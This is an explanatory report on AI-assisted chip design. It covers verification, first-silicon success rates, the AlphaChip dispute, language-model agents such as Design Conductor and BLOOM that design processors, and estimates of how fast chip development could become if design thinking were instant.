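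Fitting models more closely to chips could bring larger gains. Dally expects a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialised models. Nvidia designed its 550-billion-parameter model to use less memory when handling long texts. On the same Nvidia hardware, it generated text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three other large open models with similar accuracy, though Nvidia ran its own model with different software, which may have exaggerated the difference. These gains come partly from AI software, so adding them to an estimate of returns to chip research would double-count them if a separate estimate already covers software.

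A rough calculation supports Dally's figure for hardware alone. Halving the length of numbers twice more might quadruple speed, better sparsity might double it again, and removing the remaining instruction overhead might add 20%. Together these would make chips about ten times faster (4 × 2 × 1.2). Every step is optimistic; for example, nobody has shown that large models can train well with one-bit arithmetic throughout.

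Automated researchers could achieve that tenfold gain quickly. If the returns parameter r were 5.2 for this kind of work, a tenfold improvement would require only 56% more cumulative research (10^(1/5.2) = 1.56). Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an Epoch AI estimate that energy efficiency could improve about 200-fold within the current chip paradigm. If number formats and architecture provided a factor of 10, the remaining factor of 20 would have to come largely from better manufacturing, which depends on test wafers.

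## Chips designed with AI, from AlphaChip to language-model agents

AI systems now do some of the design work that Nvidia's engineers did to achieve those gains. Google published an AI method for laying out chips in 2021, and by 2026 language-model agents could turn a one-page description into the finished layout of a simple processor. Almost all of this work happens on computers, but at the end a company still has to manufacture the design and test whether it works.

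### From specification to tape-out

A chip design goes through five main steps, although engineers often have to return to an earlier one.

1. In the specification, they decide what the chip must do, how fast, and with how much power and area.
2. They describe the logic in a language such as Verilog, which defines how the stored bits change at each tick of the chip's clock.
3. During verification, they check that the logic does what the specification requires.
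4. For the layout, programs translate the logic into gates, place the gates and connect them with wires. Engineers then check that every signal arrives before the next clock tick.
5. At tape-out, they release the layout for mask-making and manufacture.

Software can check a chip's logic against its specification if the specification is precise enough. It can also find wires that are too close together or signals that are too slow. But its timing predictions depend on the process design kit, which engineers fit to measurements from wafers. No program can confirm that the specification describes a chip customers will want.

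### Simulation, formal proof and emulation

A simulator calculates what the circuit does at each clock tick, and engineers compare the results with a reference they trust. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, so testing them all would take 585 years at a billion tests a second. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that checked such an adder with 918,000 tests, including cases that often cause errors.

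Formal proof covers every input at once. A program treats the inputs as unknowns and tries to prove a statement about the circuit, such as that two units never write to the same memory location at the same time. But it proves only the statements that somebody thought to write down. Each extra stored bit also doubles the number of states the circuit could be in, so proofs work best on small blocks.

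Emulation means loading the design into reconfigurable chips, usually FPGAs, which run millions of instructions a second, compared with thousands in a simulator. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a processor on benchmark programs totaling 30 trillion instructions. A simulator running 10,000 instructions a second would take 95 years to finish them, and an FPGA running 10 million a second would take 35 days.

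Errors reach silicon even when a design passes all three kinds of check. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* attributes many of the hardest failures to interactions between parts that different teams verified separately. For example, power-saving software might switch off one unit while another is still waiting for data from it. Each part could pass its own tests, and the fault might appear only under a workload that nobody emulated.

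### How often the first chip works

First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough to go into production. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a success rate of 5%, down from 14.4% in 2024. According to Siemens, the rate had been about 30% for two decades before it fell to 24% in 2022.

The fall since 2024 is probably more than chance. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 320 participants working on such chips, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. But the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. Its participants also include many who work on processors and AI accelerators, so the 5% may be too low for simpler chips.

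Siemens does not identify a single cause. Its *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in 2024 was especially steep at carmakers, cloud companies and others that had begun designing chips they used to buy. Schedules may also leave too little time for checking. Harry Foster, who leads the study, told Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that 75% of projects were behind schedule that year, up from two thirds historically.

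AI has not yet reversed the decline. In 2026, 82.8% of survey participants used it in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across the whole process, according to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning methods, so these figures do not show how much language-model agents could help.

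A failed first attempt is expensive at a leading node. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a mask set for TSMC's 2 nm process costs more than $30 million. A wiring-only repair needs fewer new masks, but the company still has to wait for the wafers.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

Google's AlphaChip automates part of the layout step. A section of a chip contains large components, such as memory blocks, and many small logic gates. Their positions determine how long the wires are, and shorter wires generally make a chip faster and more efficient.

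Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described the method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). A neural network places the large components one at a time on a grid, then a conventional program positions the gates. The finished layout receives a score,

reward = −(wire length + a × congestion + b × density),

where congestion measures how crowded the wires are, density measures how crowded the components are, and a and b set their importance. As Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* explains, the system uses these scores to adjust its network, so it improves with each design. It can practise on older chips before it starts on a new one.

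The 2021 paper claimed that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts in power, speed and area. Google has since used AlphaChip in four generations of its AI processors (TPUs), according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026).

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the results. They used Google's public code, rebuilt the missing parts and tested the method on public designs. It generally did worse than a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help.

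Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that this was not a fair test of their method, because the San Diego team had not first trained the system on other designs, whereas Google had used 20. They added that the team had used much less computing power, stopped some training too early, and tested the system on designs for older manufacturing processes. The critics had said that Google's public code did not support training on other designs first, but Google disputes this. *Nature* reviewed Google's original paper after publication and let it stand, with an addendum.

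Both sides could be right about their own tests, because AlphaChip may need pre-training and a lot of computing power to beat good conventional software. But Google has not released the TPU designs behind its main comparison, so outsiders cannot repeat it. Four generations of TPUs are good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are usable, but they do not show how the same chips would have performed with the best alternative.

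Even if all of Google's claims are correct, placing the large components is only one part of chip design. If it took two months of a two-year project, doing it instantly would shorten the project by about 8%.

### AlphaEvolve, OpenAI's Jalapeño and Ricursive

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, changes a chip's logic instead of its layout. A language model proposes changes to a piece of code, automatic tests score them, and the system builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a TPU circuit used for matrix multiplication. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked without them and planned to include the change in an upcoming TPU. DeepMind acknowledged that its conventional design tools had also found this improvement at a later design step, and did not report a gain measured on a finished chip.

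OpenAI took Jalapeño, its chip for running AI models, from concept to tape-out in nine months, according to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026). Co-founder Greg Brockman said engineers had already optimised the components before AI searched for better settings. The search made parts of the chip considerably smaller and saved weeks. If it saved four weeks, the project would have taken about ten months without it, so most of the speed came from something else.

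Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million to automate chip design. At its launch, Ricursive Intelligence (2025) said it wanted to speed up every stage of chip design. Elektroniktidningen describes a narrower product that starts after engineers have finished and verified the logic. It optimises the whole chip at once, whereas engineers conventionally divide a chip into dozens of blocks. Goldie says designing a chip in a week would make custom chips worthwhile for many more uses. As of early 2026, the company had no commercial chip and had published no benchmarks, according to CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*.

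### Processors designed by language-model agents

Researchers at New York University had earlier manufactured a chip they designed in conversation with a language model, according to NYU Tandon's *From “Chip Chat” to “Chip In Hand”*. Agents in 2026 need much less guidance. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent 219 words of requirements and a reference simulator. In 12 hours, the agent designed a processor about as fast as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu did something similar with one workstation and a consumer AI subscription.

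The second version of Design Conductor took 80 hours to build a more complicated circuit, which compresses a language model's working memory and calculates with the compressed data. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) at the University of Tokyo supervised agents that developed a very simple processor into one that handles up to three instructions per clock cycle. Cui and colleagues at Berkeley let agents improve BOOM, an open-source processor that researchers had worked on for more than a decade.

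| Project | What people supplied | What the agents did | How the researchers measured the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor, first version | Requirements and a reference simulator | Wrote and checked the logic, then made the layout | Simulation and predicted clock speed |
| Design Conductor, second version | Requirements, a published algorithm and its software | Chose the architecture, then did all the later steps | Simulation and a layout for an FPGA |
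| Itoh and Kadomoto | Goals, main design ideas and approval | Wrote, tested and repaired the logic | Programs running on an FPGA board |
| Cui and colleagues | BOOM, the testing system and help with a few difficult bugs | Diagnosed bottlenecks and rewrote the logic | FPGA emulation and predicted clock speed |

None of the four teams reports manufacturing its design. The first Design Conductor processor could not go to a fab as it stands, because its layout uses an academic model of a 7 nm process that no manufacturer offers.

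Itoh and Kadomoto measured a roughly 21-fold gain in benchmark speed on FPGA boards, but their agents started from a very simple processor, while the Berkeley agents had to improve a mature one, BOOM. The resulting processor, BLOOM, completes 1.85 times as many instructions per clock cycle as BOOM, and its predicted clock speed is 27% higher in an old 130 nm process. Together, these gains make it 2.34 times as fast, with 33% more area. The final run took less than a month, after the researchers had spent many months developing the system.

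The gain is smaller in a newer process. In design software for a commercial 16 nm process, BLOOM's slowest signal path was about 14% worse than BOOM's. If that means a 14% longer delay, BLOOM would be only about 1.6 times as fast as BOOM there (1.85/1.14). The agents had optimised the timing for a different process because confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from showing them any 16 nm data.

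### Whether automated design runs short of ideas or feedback

*Why Classical Architecture Loops Strain* (2026), a textbook chapter from Harvard, argues that the bottleneck in automated design is trusted feedback. AI can propose designs faster than anyone can reject the bad ones, so more proposals soon stop helping. The chapter compares this to Amdahl's law, with trusted checks as the part that faster thinking does not speed up.

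The Berkeley project mostly supports this. Each round took 41 hours, mostly for testing. The quality of the feedback mattered too. When the agents tried only to increase the number of instructions per clock tick, one design raised it by 74% but made the slowest signal path 2.5 times as long, so the processor would have been 30% slower than the original. The agents recovered the lost clock speed only after the researchers added timing to their goals.

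In Tokyo, a change to the processor looked like an improvement over ten repetitions of a benchmark, but a test on an FPGA board showed that it needed 10% more clock ticks over 8,000 repetitions. The slowdown began at repetition 238, when part of the processor entered a state it could not leave. The full simulation confirmed the result more than three hours after the board had shown it.

The board also makes faster thinking by the agents more valuable. For the final processor, a full simulation took 3.91 hours, while preparing and running the FPGA took 24.5 minutes. If the agents needed an hour to produce each new version, cutting that hour to zero would make each round only 1.3 times as fast with the simulator, but 3.4 times as fast with the board.

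Better ideas still helped. The first Berkeley system concentrated on the processor's biggest bottlenecks, so it kept proposing changes to the same few parts. The next version had to consider every part, and instructions per tick rose about 30% faster per day. The agents drew their ideas from published research, which included decades of improvements that BOOM lacked. A company whose processors already include most of those improvements could run short of ideas much sooner.

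People still provide some of the feedback, and Krishna and colleagues call human review the main bottleneck for the second version of Design Conductor. The first version sometimes made timing mistakes, such as assuming that fewer lines of code would make a circuit faster, which were corrected using timing reports. It also tended to produce slower processors when the requirements did not include a measurable limit on clock cycles per instruction. Automated researchers could write better tests and faster simulators, so more thinking could relieve much of the feedback shortage in design. But finding faults that appear only in a manufactured chip would still require making the chip.

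### What would remain if design thinking were instant

Krishna and colleagues estimate that a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to design. The table uses 24 months for design and, as in the earlier estimate, ten days for masks and 120 days for wafers. The times for packaging, testing and corrections are rough assumptions. Even if thinking were instant, the design would still take a month because simulators and layout programs need time to run.

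| Step | Months today | Months with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Design, up to tape-out | 24 | 1 |
| Masks and wafers | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Packaging | 1 | 1 |
| Testing chips and diagnosing faults | 2 | 1 |
| **Total if the first attempt works** | **31.3** | **7.3** |
| Each repeat run, including the correction | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| **Total with one repeat run** | **39.6** | **14.1** |
| **Total with two repeat runs** | **47.9** | **20.9** |

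If AI designed the chip instantly, about 23% of the development time would remain with no repeat runs, 36% with one and 44% with two. Development would therefore be 4.3, 2.8 or 2.3 times as fast. If AI also prevented the errors that cause two repeat runs, the total would fall from 47.9 months to 7.3, making development 6.6 times as fast.

Automated designers could also tape out several different designs at once instead of waiting to correct the first. At the old success rate of 30%, three designs would have a 66% chance of including at least one that worked, if their faults were independent. At the current 5%, the chance would be 14%. Designs from the same AI system would probably share some faults, which would lower both chances. The extra masks would cost about $60 million at 2 nm.

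Fabs can shorten repeat runs by holding some wafers back before the wiring layers. If a repair affected only the wiring and using these wafers halved the processing time, a repeat run would take 4.8 months instead of 6.8. Faster wafer processing would shorten every run, including the first. With the 15-day runs that Rapidus is aiming for, a chip designed instantly would be ready in 3.8 months if it worked the first time, or 7.1 months with one full repeat run.
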